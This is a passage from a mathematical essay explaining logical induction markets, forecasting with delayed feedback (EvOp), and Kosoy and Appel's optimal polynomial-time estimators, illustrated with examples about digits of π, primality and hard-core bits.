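$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big) \;:\; n\geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\Big\}$$

is bounded below but not above. In words, there is some amount that the trader never loses more than, in any plausible world on any day, but there is no limit on what the trader might have gained. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

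### Selling sevens at 50 cents

Suppose the $n$th statement says that the digit of π at position $2^n$ is a 7, and that the market charges 50 cents for every such statement. Suppose also that a tenth of these digits are sevens, both overall and in any subsequence that a fast rule can pick out, and that the deductive process settles the $n$th statement on day $2^n$.

A trader who sells one share of the $n$th statement for 50 cents on each day $n$ does not exploit the market, because the possible loss has no limit. This holds even though the trader seems certain to get rich, since the shares are worth 10 cents on average. By day 1,024 the process has settled the first ten statements. If one of them was true, the trader has earned $5 on them and paid out $1. The digits for the other 1,014 sales are still unsettled, so the trader's net worth is −$503 in the plausible world where they are all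 sevens and +$511 in the one where none are. By day 1,048,576 the range runs from about −$524,000 to +$524,000.

A more careful trader sells one share and waits until the process settles it before selling the next. The sales fall on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. The trader never has more than 50 cents at risk on an open sale and makes an average of 40 cents on each settled sale. Its net worth therefore has a lower limit but no upper limit, so this trader does exploit the market. It can check whether a statement is settled by running the deductive process for as long as the time limit allows, and noticing late only delays the next sale.

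A fixed price of 50 cents therefore fails the criterion, as does any price that exceeds 10 cents by some fixed amount on infinitely many days. A buyer who waits in the same way can profit from prices that are too low. The successful trader in this example has to wait a very long time, because its fifth sale settles on day $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits.

### How this compares with betting on a sequence

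Logical induction uses the same ingredients as the betting definition of randomness, with some changes.

| | Betting on a random sequence | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The members, in order | Truth values of sentences, which may arrive late or never |
| Odds | The bias $p$ or the day's forecast | The day's prices |
| Capital | One amount, never negative | Net worth in each plausible world, never below some fixed debt |
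| Success | Capital exceeds every bound | Net worth exceeds every bound in some plausible worlds |

The odds are fair in both cases because every order has a net value of zero at the day's prices. Letting the gambler borrow up to a fixed $b$ dollars is equivalent to giving the gambler $b$ dollars at the start.

More importantly, a trader can now combine bets on different sentences. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and the process then publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$". In every world that remains plausible, at least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has made at least $5, even if the axioms never decide either sentence. A trader who keeps finding such bargains exploits the market without needing an opinion about which sentence is true. The criterion enforces coherence by ruling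 out this kind of exploitation.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why plausible worlds are needed. If a market paid out only when somebody proved a sentence, traders would be betting on whether it was provable, and shares in a sentence that the axioms leave undecided would be worthless, as would shares in its negation. In every plausible world, a share of $\varphi$ and a share of "not $\varphi$" are together worth a dollar, so their prices have to approach a total of 100%.

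The same rule counts some profits that nobody can ever collect. Suppose $\varphi$ is undecidable and its price falls towards 0. A trader buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. All the shares together cost at most a dollar. A world where $\varphi$ is true always remains plausible, and in that world each share is worth a dollar, so the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit. The price of an undecidable sentence therefore can't tend to 0 or, by a symmetric argument, to 1. It seems right to rule out becoming certain without a proof, but the criterion does so by counting paper profits, and it doesn't determine where between 0 and 1 the price should end up.

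### How to build such a market

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion for any deductive process. It starts with a single trader. On day $n$ the algorithm reads the trader's order and looks for prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing.

With one sentence, this is just defensive forecasting. If the trader orders $5(0.1-p)$ shares at price $p$, the algorithm sets the price at 10 cents, where the trader orders nothing. With many sentences, the order for each may depend on the prices of all the others. Consider the adjustment

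$$p_\varphi \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p_\varphi + \text{shares of } \varphi \text{ ordered at these prices})\big),$$

made to all the prices at once. It is continuous and always yields another list of prices between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the trader orders nothing, or buys only at a full dollar, or sells only for nothing, and can't gain in any world. A computer can find a close approximation by trying every list of fractions in turn. The algorithm tolerates a gain of up to $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which adds up to less than a dollar over all time.

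The algorithm handles all polynomial-time traders at once by merging them into one trader, which the paper calls a trading firm. If it just added up their orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains, so it first puts each trader on a budget. Separately for each whole number $b$, it scales down any order that could take the trader's losses past $b$ dollars in some plausible world. This doesn't affect a trader whose losses always stay below $b$ dollars.

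The algorithm then lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, which yields every fast trader at least once. The $k$th trader joins the firm on day $k$, and the version with budget $b$ has its orders multiplied by $2^{-k-b}$. The most that the whole firm can lose is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2 \text{ dollars}.$$

If any fast trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. The firm's gain would be at least a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gain, minus at most $2, so the firm would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm never gains more than a dollar. So no fast trader exploits the market.

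This proof also limits how much each trader can win. For the tenth trader with a budget of $3, the multiplier is $2^{-13}$, or 1/8,192. Since the firm gains at most $1 and its other members lose at most $2, this trader cannot gain more than $3 × 8,192 = $24,576. For the thousandth trader, with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6 × 10^{301}$ dollars. Multipliers that shrink more slowly would work equally well. Replacing $2^{-k}$ with $1/(k(k+1))$ lowers the thousandth trader's limit to about $6 million.

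### What follows from the criterion

The properties involving coherence and frequencies both follow from the criterion, although neither is part of its definition. The proof of each property describes a trader who would exploit any market that lacked it.

The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high forever. These limiting prices are coherent. If a fast program lists theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$, then the price $P_n(\varphi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas. After checking enough of them, Hardy could believe the next one before anyone had proved it.

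Prices also come to satisfy relations between sentences before the deductive process has settled which sentences are true. Suppose a fast program can list groups of seven sentences, and exactly three sentences in each group are true. As $n$ grows, the sum of the seven prices in the $n$th group on day $n$ approaches 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. Inductive coherence, which required this kind of agreement for groups of three with one true member, follows from the criterion as a special case.

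Suppose the $n$th question asks whether a particular $n$-digit number $N$ is prime. A probability of $1/\ln N$ is reasonable for someone who has not tested any divisors. But some primality tests run in polynomial time, so a trader can find the answer before betting, and a logical inductor's prices for these questions must approach 0 or 1.

For questions that are harder to answer, we need to compare prices with frequencies. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the $i$th statement on a list is true and 0 if it is false, and let the axioms decide every statement on the list. A weighting gives the $i$th statement a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights must have an infinite sum. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting is just a selection rule. Intermediate weights are useful because a rule that reads the market's prices has to respond to them continuously, as traders do. The market's bias under a weighting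 is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\varphi_i)-t_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i}.$$

The first theorem, recurring unbiasedness, covers every weighting whose formula a fast program can output. As $n$ grows, the bias repeatedly comes as close to 0 as we like, so if it converges, it converges to 0. Recurring calibration is the case where the weights select the days when the price lies between two values, such as 79% and 81%. If the frequency of truth on those days converges, its limit lies between the same two values.

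The bias can't stay away from 0 forever, because a trader could keep profiting from it. Suppose that from some day on, prices are too high by an average of at least 5 cents. A trader can sell a tiny fraction of a share of each statement over a very long stretch, wait for the process to settle the whole batch, and then start again. Each batch brings in about the same profit, with a limited amount at risk. But if the bias keeps swinging between positive and negative, a batch may end at an unprofitable moment, so the theorem guarantees only that the bias returns to 0.

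A second theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, guarantees convergence to 0 when the weighting selects statements far enough apart that a program can work out whether each one was true before the next comes up. In the example of the sevens, a weighting that uses only days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on would qualify.

### Statements that look random

These two theorems concern averages, and a market could have the right average while every single price was wrong. For statements that look random, Garrabrant and colleagues prove something stronger. They call a list of statements pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

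$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} \to p$$

for every weighting that a fast program can write down as a continuous formula in the market's prices. If a fast program can write out such a list, then

$$P_n(\varphi_n)\to p.$$

The conclusion applies to individual prices because the weights may depend on those prices. If infinitely many prices were above $p+\varepsilon$, the statements with those prices would form a selection in which the fraction of truths was still only $p$. A trader could sell them one at a time, like the careful seller of sevens.

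So if the $n$th statement says that the digit of π at position Ackermann($n$,$n$) is a 7, and no such weighting can predict these digits, the market's price for that statement on day $n$ approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. Prices for the Benford test's statements likewise approach 30.1 cents if those statements are pseudorandom in this sense.

The definition tests the truth values with weightings, a softened form of selection rules, so Ville's sequence, in which no prefix has fewer 1s than 0s, can still pass. Because the theorem assumes pseudorandomness, a weaker definition of it makes the theorem stronger, and the theorem still requires prices to approach 50% on Ville's sequence. The definition also doesn't set how fast frequencies must converge, so flips of coins whose bias drifts slowly to one half typically satisfy it, even though they can't produce an irreducible pattern.

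In another respect, the assumption is demanding, because the weightings can read the market's prices and the market computes for much longer than any trader. A list of statements may look random to every polynomial-time program working alone, yet the prices may reveal some of the answers. The $n$th digit in the example of the sevens takes about $2^n$ steps to compute, and an algorithm that simulates $n$ traders and searches for prices may well use more than that on day $n$. If its prices help to predict the digits, the theorem doesn't apply. The market presumably can't compute the digits at Ackermann positions either. So 10% is correct relative to what the market can reveal, and a market with more computing time might have to assign a different probability.

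### When the right answer looks badly calibrated

Some lists of statements have no limiting frequency of truths even though an obvious probability is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one from blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on statements. Every statement in the $k$th block says that the digit of π at position Ackermann($k$,$k$) is even. Someone who can't predict these digits should assign 50% to every statement.

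The following table shows the results if the first five blocks happen to be true, false, true, true and false.

| Block | Statements in it | Value | True statements so far | Brier score of always saying 100% | True blocks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9% | 0.91 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91% | 0.09 | 67% |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 99% | 0.01 | 75% |
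| 5 | 10,000 | false | 10% | 0.90 | 60% |

A forecaster who always says 50% is right to do so, but 99% of the statements so far have been true by the end of the fourth block and 10% by the end of the fifth. The forecaster's Brier score is always 0.25. Somebody who always says 100% has a score of 0.01 after the fourth block and looks like a far better forecaster.

The delay causes the trouble, because forecasters must answer all 10,000 copies in the fifth block before they learn whether the first one was true, so a single lucky guess counts 10,000 times. This can also happen outside contrived lists. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) consider a program that learns to predict large physics simulations from smaller ones. If many of the large simulations contain copies of the same chaotic subsystem, a single guess about its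 behaviour will be right or wrong many times over.

In one version, a real coin toss decides each block, so 50% is certainly the right forecast. A common standard in machine learning is average regret, the amount by which a forecaster's average loss exceeds that of the best rival on a list. Suppose the rivals are one gambler who always says heads and one who always says tails. Each new block contains about nine tenths of all the forecasts so far. If it comes up heads, the first gambler's average loss is at most 0.1, while a forecaster who always says 50% has an average loss of 0.25 and therefore a regret of at least 0.15. If it comes up tails, that forecaster's regret is also at least 0.15, because the second gambler's average loss is at most 0.1.

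No forecaster can avoid this. Anyone whose average forecast for a block is 50% or less does badly when the block's coin comes up heads, and anyone whose average is 50% or more does badly when it comes up tails. To avoid both, a forecaster's average would have to be on the correct side of 50% for every coin, and with probability 1 this fails infinitely often. Low regret is therefore impossible here, so it can't be used to distinguish the honest forecaster from the gamblers.

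Giving later forecasts less weight solves the problem for some lists but not others. For example, if we multiply the $n$th loss by $1/n$, each block counts about equally. But if the $k$th coin decides $10^{10^k}$ forecasts, each block has about ten times the total weight of the one before, and the problem returns. We could choose weights to suit each list only if we already knew how the list worked.

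### Betting only after the last answer is in

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead compare forecasters only on forecasts spaced far enough apart that the answer to each is known before the next is made. In the list of coins, that leaves at most about one forecast per block. For a fair coin, the expected Brier score is 0.5 for someone who says 100% and 0.25 for someone who says 50%. After twenty coins, the total score of the gambler who always says heads is on average about 5 points worse than the honest forecaster's. By then the two have made more than $10^{19}$ forecasts, nearly all of which the comparison leaves out.

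Their algorithm, EvOp, has a numbered list of forecasters to choose from. For each pair $i$ and $j$, and each whole number $m$, it goes through the forecasts in order and picks out a subsequence on which the two differ by more than $1/m$, always waiting for one answer before picking the next forecast. It adds up $i$'s losses minus $j$'s, less a small allowance at each step. Forecaster $i$'s score is the largest value of

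$$i-j-m+\text{(the total for } i \text{ against } j)$$

over all $j$ and $m$, and EvOp copies the forecaster with the lowest score. The term $i$ favours forecasters near the top of the list. The terms $-j$ and $-m$ prevent an obscure rival, or a tiny disagreement, from counting for much until the evidence has built up.

A forecaster who keeps differing from the true probabilities by more than $1/m$ loses more on average at every step than one who gives them, so the first forecaster's score eventually rises without limit. EvOp's forecasts provably converge to the correct ones on any subsequence where some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities and the answers eventually arrive. There is no guarantee if the best forecaster on the list is good but doesn't give the true probabilities. Because EvOp discards so many forecasts, the bounds on how long convergence takes are, in the paper's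 words, "very, very weak".

The second theorem about pseudorandom statements in *Logical Induction* uses the same idea. Choose a function $f$ with $f(n) > n$ that says how long to wait after day $n$. A weighting is patient if, for some constant $C$,

$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \leq C \quad\text{for every } n.$$

For the list of blocks, we can take $f(n)=10n$. Any stretch from $n$ to $10n$ touches at most two blocks, so a weighting that gives each block a total weight of 1 is patient with $C=2$. Under this weighting, the frequency of truth is the share of blocks that are true, shown in the last column of the table. If the parities of the digits look random, this share tends to 50%. The weighting that counts every statement equally is not patient, so the swings in its frequency of truth no longer matter.

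The theorem requires the frequencies to be right only under patient weightings, for some choice of $f$. If $f$ requires longer waits, fewer weightings are patient, so more lists satisfy the condition. The prices must still converge to the right probability, because the trader who would profit if they didn't is patient. Like the seller of sevens, this trader limits the number of open shares it holds. On the list of blocks, a logical inductor's prices therefore approach 50%, assuming nobody can predict the digits.

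This version also allows the right probability to change from statement to statement. If a list alternates between statements that a digit is 7 and statements that a digit is even, the prices on day $n$ approach 10% and 50% in turn. The probabilities can also depend on the market's own prices, as long as a fast program can write down the continuous formula that gives them.

### How long would it take?

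All these guarantees hold in the limit. For any margin of error, there is a day after which the prices on a given list stay within it, but the theorems do not identify that day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate in general how long a theorem's price takes to approach 100%. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every level below 100%, a day by which the sentence's price would exceed that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to something below 100%, so for some level the deadline passes and the price is still too low. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

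This rules out a single formula for all sentences but leaves open whether useful bounds exist for particular kinds of list. The limit on each trader's winnings does bound the number of errors that the trader can exploit. If the careful seller of sevens is the tenth trader on the list and has a budget of $3, it can win at most $24,576. At 40 cents a sale, this allows the market to overcharge about 61,000 times. But the sales take place on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, and the 61,000th falls on a day whose number is an exponential tower of about 61,000 twos.

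The market could adjust much earlier, since the criterion doesn't force it to make every error it allows. The careful seller also isn't necessarily the fastest trader. Another program might quickly estimate the frequency of sevens from earlier digits that the process has already settled, and the market would have to respond to that program too. But the proofs don't guarantee that any of this happens soon.

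Running time is a separate problem. The published algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds suitable prices, and enforces the budgets by checking every truth assignment that the published theorems still allow. A hundred logically unconnected sentences have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which considers every computable hypothesis. No computer can run Solomonoff's theory, but it resembles some practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest trying a market with simple traders in a narrow field, using standard numerical methods to find approximate prices, and leave the question of whether this would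 work to experiment.

The polynomial time limit depends partly on how one counts days. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that no exponential-time trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices if we keep only those from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day $2^{2^n}$ for each $n$). Once $n$ is large, such a trader has far fewer than $2^{2^n}$ steps to prepare its $n$th order, so a polynomial-time trader in the original market could imitate it by trading only on those days. A market whose prices on those days resist exponential-time traders need not be a logical inductor, because its prices on the other days could be anything. The construction would still work if the market were restricted to linear-time traders, though the prices would reflect fewer patterns.

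### Ruined days and unlisted questions

A logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. Traders can make a lot of money that day, but only a finite amount, so the change doesn't let any of them exploit the market. Like other standards based on long-run betting, the criterion doesn't guarantee that any particular price is good, and assigning a 95% probability today to a remote digit being a 9 doesn't violate it.

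The support for a sentence's price on a single day comes from the lists that the sentence belongs to. For example, the statement that a certain program outputs 17 on input 32 is on the list of statements that the program outputs 17 on input $n$, for each $n$, and on the list of statements that it outputs $n$ on input 32. A logical inductor's prices eventually become reasonable along each of these lists, but we can't tell from the theorems whether this happens before or after the list reaches this statement.

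Some important mathematical questions may not belong to a useful list. In the comments on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield recalled how opinion on the Poincaré conjecture changed. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts had no consensus about it until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture about three-dimensional spaces. Evidence for other parts of that conjecture then convinced the experts that the Poincaré conjecture was true. Corfield considered such analogies central to what mathematicians believe and expected logical induction to explain little about them.

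Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Yuan's commenters and a coauthor of *Logical Induction*, replied that a logical inductor does detect some analogies. If a fast program can list two series of sentences that nearly always agree in truth value, the prices of one series will come to track those of the other, except where there is a better way to predict the difference. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies could be written as two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued more broadly that if mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses that a polynomial-time program can carry out, that program is one of the traders, and the market's prices must become at least as accurate as its guesses.

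That answer is convincing for a procedure that someone can apply to thousands of conjectures whose answers later become known. It is less helpful for the Poincaré conjecture, which came up once. A trader with a brilliant argument about a single sentence can make only a limited profit from it, and the market can afford that loss.

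## What is the best estimate over a population of questions?

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) presents a theory for judging a probability by how well the method behind it does on a whole population of questions. The paper introduces the theory with a bet between two friends who see a car with the licence plate 7614829. One of them bets that the number is composite, at odds of ten to one in the other's favour.

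The second friend can't test the number for primality in their head, but can start from the rule that a number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. Since $\ln 7614829$ is about 15.85, that gives 6.3%. The number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by $2 \times \tfrac32 \times \tfrac54 = 3.75$, to nearly 24%. (Kosoy and Appel start from a rounded 6% and get 22%.) At ten to one, the bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. So the friend accepts the bet, but loses because the number is not prime, since $7614829 = 271 \times 28099$.

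Someone with more time could have gone on dividing. Ruling out 7, 11 and 13 raises the estimate to 33%, and ruling out every prime below 271 raises it to about 63%. Dividing by 271 then drops it to 0. On this number, the extra work makes the estimate worse until the last step, and an unthinking guess of 0% would have been more accurate than any of the earlier estimates. The 24% estimate can therefore be justified only by considering other licence plates too. *New paper* (2016), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an estimator of this kind as giving probabilities to an entire family of questions at once rather than to an isolated one.

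Unlike Gaifman and Garrabrant, Kosoy and Appel do not start from the sentences of a formal logic. Anyone can settle a bet on a licence plate in a known amount of time by testing the number, but a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" might stay open forever, so it is much less clear to them that such a sentence has a meaningful probability.

### The smallest error a fast program can reach

Suppose somebody draws $x$ from a known distribution and reveals only part of it. The best guess at some quantity $f(x)$ is then the average of $f$ over all the values of $x$ that fit the revealed part. This average has the smallest mean squared error of all guesses that depend only on that part. Kosoy and Appel also look for the smallest error, but among guesses that a fast program can compute when given all of $x$, so the limit is computing time rather than missing information.

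A distributional estimation problem consists of a function $f$, which gives the right answer to each question, and a probability distribution $D_k$ over questions for each whole number $k$. For yes-or-no questions $f$ is 1 or 0. In the simplest case $k$ is the length of the question, so $D_k$ might pick a $k$-digit number at random. An estimator $P$ receives $k$ and a question $x$, and has a number of steps polynomial in $k$ to output a number. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator $Q$,

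$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k)$$

for some negligible $\varepsilon$, meaning one that shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$. Both expectations are Brier scores averaged over the population. An optimal estimator can have a large error, so long as no fast program does noticeably better. Ann, who gave 50% to every claim that a hundred-digit number is even, fails because a program that reads the last digit makes no errors at all.

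The licence plate example doesn't strictly fit this definition, as Kosoy and Appel admit in a footnote. Primality tests run in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator for primes has to be right nearly always and couldn't answer 24%. They suggest using a smaller class of estimators, such as those that run very quickly on many parallel processors, but don't develop the idea.

### Errors that no fast program can predict

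There is another way to state the standard. Let $S$ be any polynomial-time program with bounded output, which may look at the question and at the estimate $P(x)$. Kosoy and Appel require that

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\big[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))\big]\Big|$$

be negligible. We can read $S$ as the number of tickets that a gambler sells at the price $P(x)$, with a negative number for a purchase. The expression is then the size of the gambler's average profit or loss, so the condition rules out any gambler who does noticeably better than break even. (Multiaccuracy, a condition from research on fair prediction, has the same form.) Unlike a trader in a logical inductor's market, this gambler may switch abruptly from buying to selling, because the answers don't depend on the estimates. For questions that do ask about the estimates, Kosoy and Appel report that they need a fixed-point theorem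 and estimators with a random element in their instructions.

An estimator that satisfies the gambling condition is optimal. For any rival $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(Q-P)].$$

The last term is twice the profit of a gambler who sells $Q-P$ tickets, so it is negligible. The middle term can't be negative. So $Q$ can't beat $P$ by more than a negligible amount.

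For the converse, suppose that $P$ is optimal and that some gambler, whose orders $S$ lie between −1 and 1, makes an average profit of $c$. Then $P$ tends to be too high where $S$ is positive and too low where it is negative. The corrected estimator $P - tS$ has a mean squared error of at most

$$\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2] - 2tc + t^2,$$

and with $t=c$ this is an improvement of $c^2$. Since no rival improves on $P$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the profit $c$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If no rival can lower the error by more than one in a million, a gambler may still make up to one part in a thousand.

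The square root of a negligible quantity is also negligible, so the loss doesn't matter here, though it does for the weaker error standards that Kosoy and Appel need later. In that general setting, the right $t$ may also vary with $k$ in a way that no fast program can compute, so the proof gives the rival a few extra bits that specify $t$.

### A puzzle whose best answer is 50%

To show that a particular estimator is optimal, one has to prove that no fast program beats it, which is usually too hard. Kosoy and Appel give an example that relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

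Let $g$ be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Draw two random strings $x$ and $y$ of $k$ bits each. The puzzle is to decide, given $g(x)$ and $y$, whether $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $y$ has a 1. If $x=1011$ and $y=0110$, those are the second and third positions, where $x$ has a 0 and a 1, so the answer is yes. Only one input gives the output $g(x)$, so $g(x)$ and $y$ determine the answer. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no polynomial-time program can guess it correctly noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers call such an answer a hard-core bit.

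The constant estimate of 50% is therefore optimal, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Suppose that some fast program $Q$ had an error of 0.24. We could turn its estimates into guesses by answering "yes" with probability $Q$. Each guess would be wrong with probability $|Q-f|$, and the average of $|Q-f|$ is at most the square root of the average of its square, here $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. The guesses would be right at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the theorem once $k$ is large.

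The 50% depends on how the puzzle is posed. If it showed $x$ and $y$ instead of $g(x)$ and $y$, the answers would be the same, but anybody could easily compute them. So if we translate the questions of one population into those of another and apply an optimal estimator for the second, the result may not be optimal for the first. Kosoy and Appel prove that it is optimal if a fast program can take a translated question and draw at random from the original questions that lead to it, which no fast program can do for a one-way function.

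### Which laws of probability survive?

Calibration follows from optimality. Suppose an estimator gives between 70% and 80% to a share $\alpha$ of the population, and that its estimates there are too high by $b$ on average. A rival who subtracts $b$ from exactly these estimates lowers the mean squared error by $\alpha b^2$. This can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so

$$b \leq \sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}.$$

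If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the estimates for a group that makes up 1% of the population can be off by one percentage point on average, and the estimates for a group that makes up 0.01% can be off by ten points. Kosoy and Appel prove a bound of this form, up to a constant, for any group that a fast program can pick out, given enough extra bits to state the correction. Ann's kind of calibration therefore isn't enough to pass.

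Estimates that satisfy the gambling condition are additive. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ satisfy it for two kinds of event that never occur together, a gambler's profit against $P_1+P_2$ is the sum of the profits against each, so $P_1+P_2$ satisfies the condition for the event that either one occurs.

This doesn't bring back logical omniscience. The argument from $1+1=2$ needed $P(A)\leq P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$. The corresponding law for a population is that if every question with property $A$ also has property $B$, the estimates for $A$ can't noticeably exceed those for $B$ on average. "$1+1=2$" holds for every question, but the puzzle's answer is "yes" for only about half of them, so the law doesn't force the estimates for "yes" up to 100%. Nothing in the theory constrains how the two estimates compare on an individual question where the implication happens to hold.

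Conditional probability could mean two things here. We could divide the estimate for "$L$ and $M$" by the estimate for $M$, so that 12% and 40% give 30%. Or we could discard all questions without property $M$ and look for an optimal estimator on the rest. Kosoy and Appel show that the first method yields an optimal estimator for the second task. The permitted error is inversely proportional to the share of the population with property $M$, so if that share is 2%, the permitted error is 50 times as large.

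Optimal conditional estimators give stable estimates conditional on a falsehood, which classical probability doesn't. Suppose the answer to a hard-core puzzle is "no", and we ask whether the answer would differ from the last bit of $y$ (counting "yes" as 1) if it were "yes". The sensible reply is "yes" exactly when $y$ ends in 0. In ordinary logic a false premise implies everything, so the question has no useful answer. But the conditional estimator can't detect that the premise is false, and it gives the sensible reply. In general, two optimal conditional estimators agree on average even where the condition fails, provided the estimated probability of the condition never falls too low.

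The product rule for probabilities requires a notion of independence. If two hard-core puzzles use separately drawn strings, the probability that both answers are "yes" should be $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If the second puzzle is a copy of the first, the probability is $\tfrac12$. In the first case, seeing the second puzzle with its answer doesn't help a solver with the first, because the solver could have made up such a puzzle by choosing $x$ and $y$ and computing $g(x)$. Kosoy and Appel prove the product rule for cases like this, in which a fast program can generate the second question together with an unbiased estimate of its answer. They regard the theorem as one of their central results but don't try to define independence in general.

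Optimal estimates are nearly unique. If $P$ and $Q$ both satisfy the gambling condition, the gambler can order $P-Q$ tickets against each. Both $\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(P-Q)]$ and $\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)(P-Q)]$ are then negligible, and so is their difference, which is $\mathbb{E}[(P-Q)^2]$. This corresponds to the agreement between Clara and Dan for sequences, but it holds only on average. If the mean squared difference is one in a million, the two estimators can still disagree by 10 percentage points on one question in ten thousand, possibly including the licence plate in the street.

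### Do optimal estimators exist?

Kosoy and Appel's optimal estimators always exist, but they may use advice, a string that depends on $k$ but not on the particular question. MIRI compares this to a program with infinitely long source code. More practically, the advice can be seen as the result of a slow computation, done once in advance, that a fast program then uses. But the advice may also be something that no computation could produce.

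In this construction, the questions have a size $J$ and the estimator has a separate time budget $k$. For each $J$ and $k$, the advice is the program, up to a certain length, that has the smallest average error when run for $k$ steps, and the estimator runs that program. Kosoy's post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* gives an earlier version, in which the program has at most $\log k$ bits. Kosoy's post *Optimal predictor schemes* applies such a theorem to the true sentences of a formal logic, where whoever supplies the advice needs to know which sentences are true.

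The hard part is that a rival may use $k^2$ steps where the estimator has $k$, and might do better. As the budget grows from $k$ to $k^2$ to $k^4$ and so on, the smallest reachable error on yes-or-no questions falls from at most 0.25 towards 0, so it can drop by 0.01 or more at most 25 times. Kosoy and Appel therefore replace "negligible" with a condition that tolerates occasional large shortfalls. For some constant $M$ and polynomial $p$, the shortfall $\varepsilon(J,k)$ has to satisfy

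$$\sum_{k\geq 2}\frac{\varepsilon(J,k)}{k\log k}\;\leq\; M\log\log p(J).$$

This is a weak demand, because an estimator can meet it even if it answers at random until its budget passes $2^{(\log J)^2}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ steps for questions of size 1,000. Kosoy and Appel note a related effect, that any function computable in such "quasi-polynomial" time counts as one the estimator should be certain about.

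The estimator doesn't need advice if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of them. Such problems are called samplable. The program is like an examiner who knows the answers to questions that the candidates can't solve. Hard-core puzzles are samplable. So is the problem of finding the second-to-last binary digit of a number's smaller prime factor, if the program makes the number by multiplying two random primes. For a samplable problem, the estimator generates about $(\log k)^2$ questions with answers and tries every program of up to about $\log k$ bits on them, for $k$ steps each. It then uses the program with the smallest squared error on these questions to estimate the answer to the real one.

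With $k = 2^{20}$, about a million, this means running about two million programs on 800 practice questions, or nearly $2\times10^{15}$ steps. The proof allows each program's measured error to be off by $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. Always answering 50% has an error of only 0.25, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this budget. It does show that a single algorithm without advice is eventually competitive with every polynomial-time algorithm, including those with logarithmic advice.

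For some problems there is provably no optimal estimator without advice. Let $D_k$ contain just one question, whether the digit of π at position $2^k$ is a 7. One rival estimator always outputs 0% and another always outputs 100%. For every $k$, one of the two is exactly right. An optimal estimator can't do noticeably worse than either, so it must be almost exactly right for every $k$. If no polynomial-time program can compute these digits, no estimator is optimal, including one that always outputs 10%.

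Now let $D_k$ pick a random position between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$. If a tenth of the digits in that range are sevens, 10% is the best constant estimate, and it is optimal if no fast program can predict the digits better.

Intermediate cases are less clear. Kosoy and Appel consider a complete problem for NP, one that all NP problems with samplable questions reduce to. It has an optimal estimator with logarithmic advice, but probably none without advice. They left open whether a fixed number of advice bits is enough.

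### Who chooses the population?

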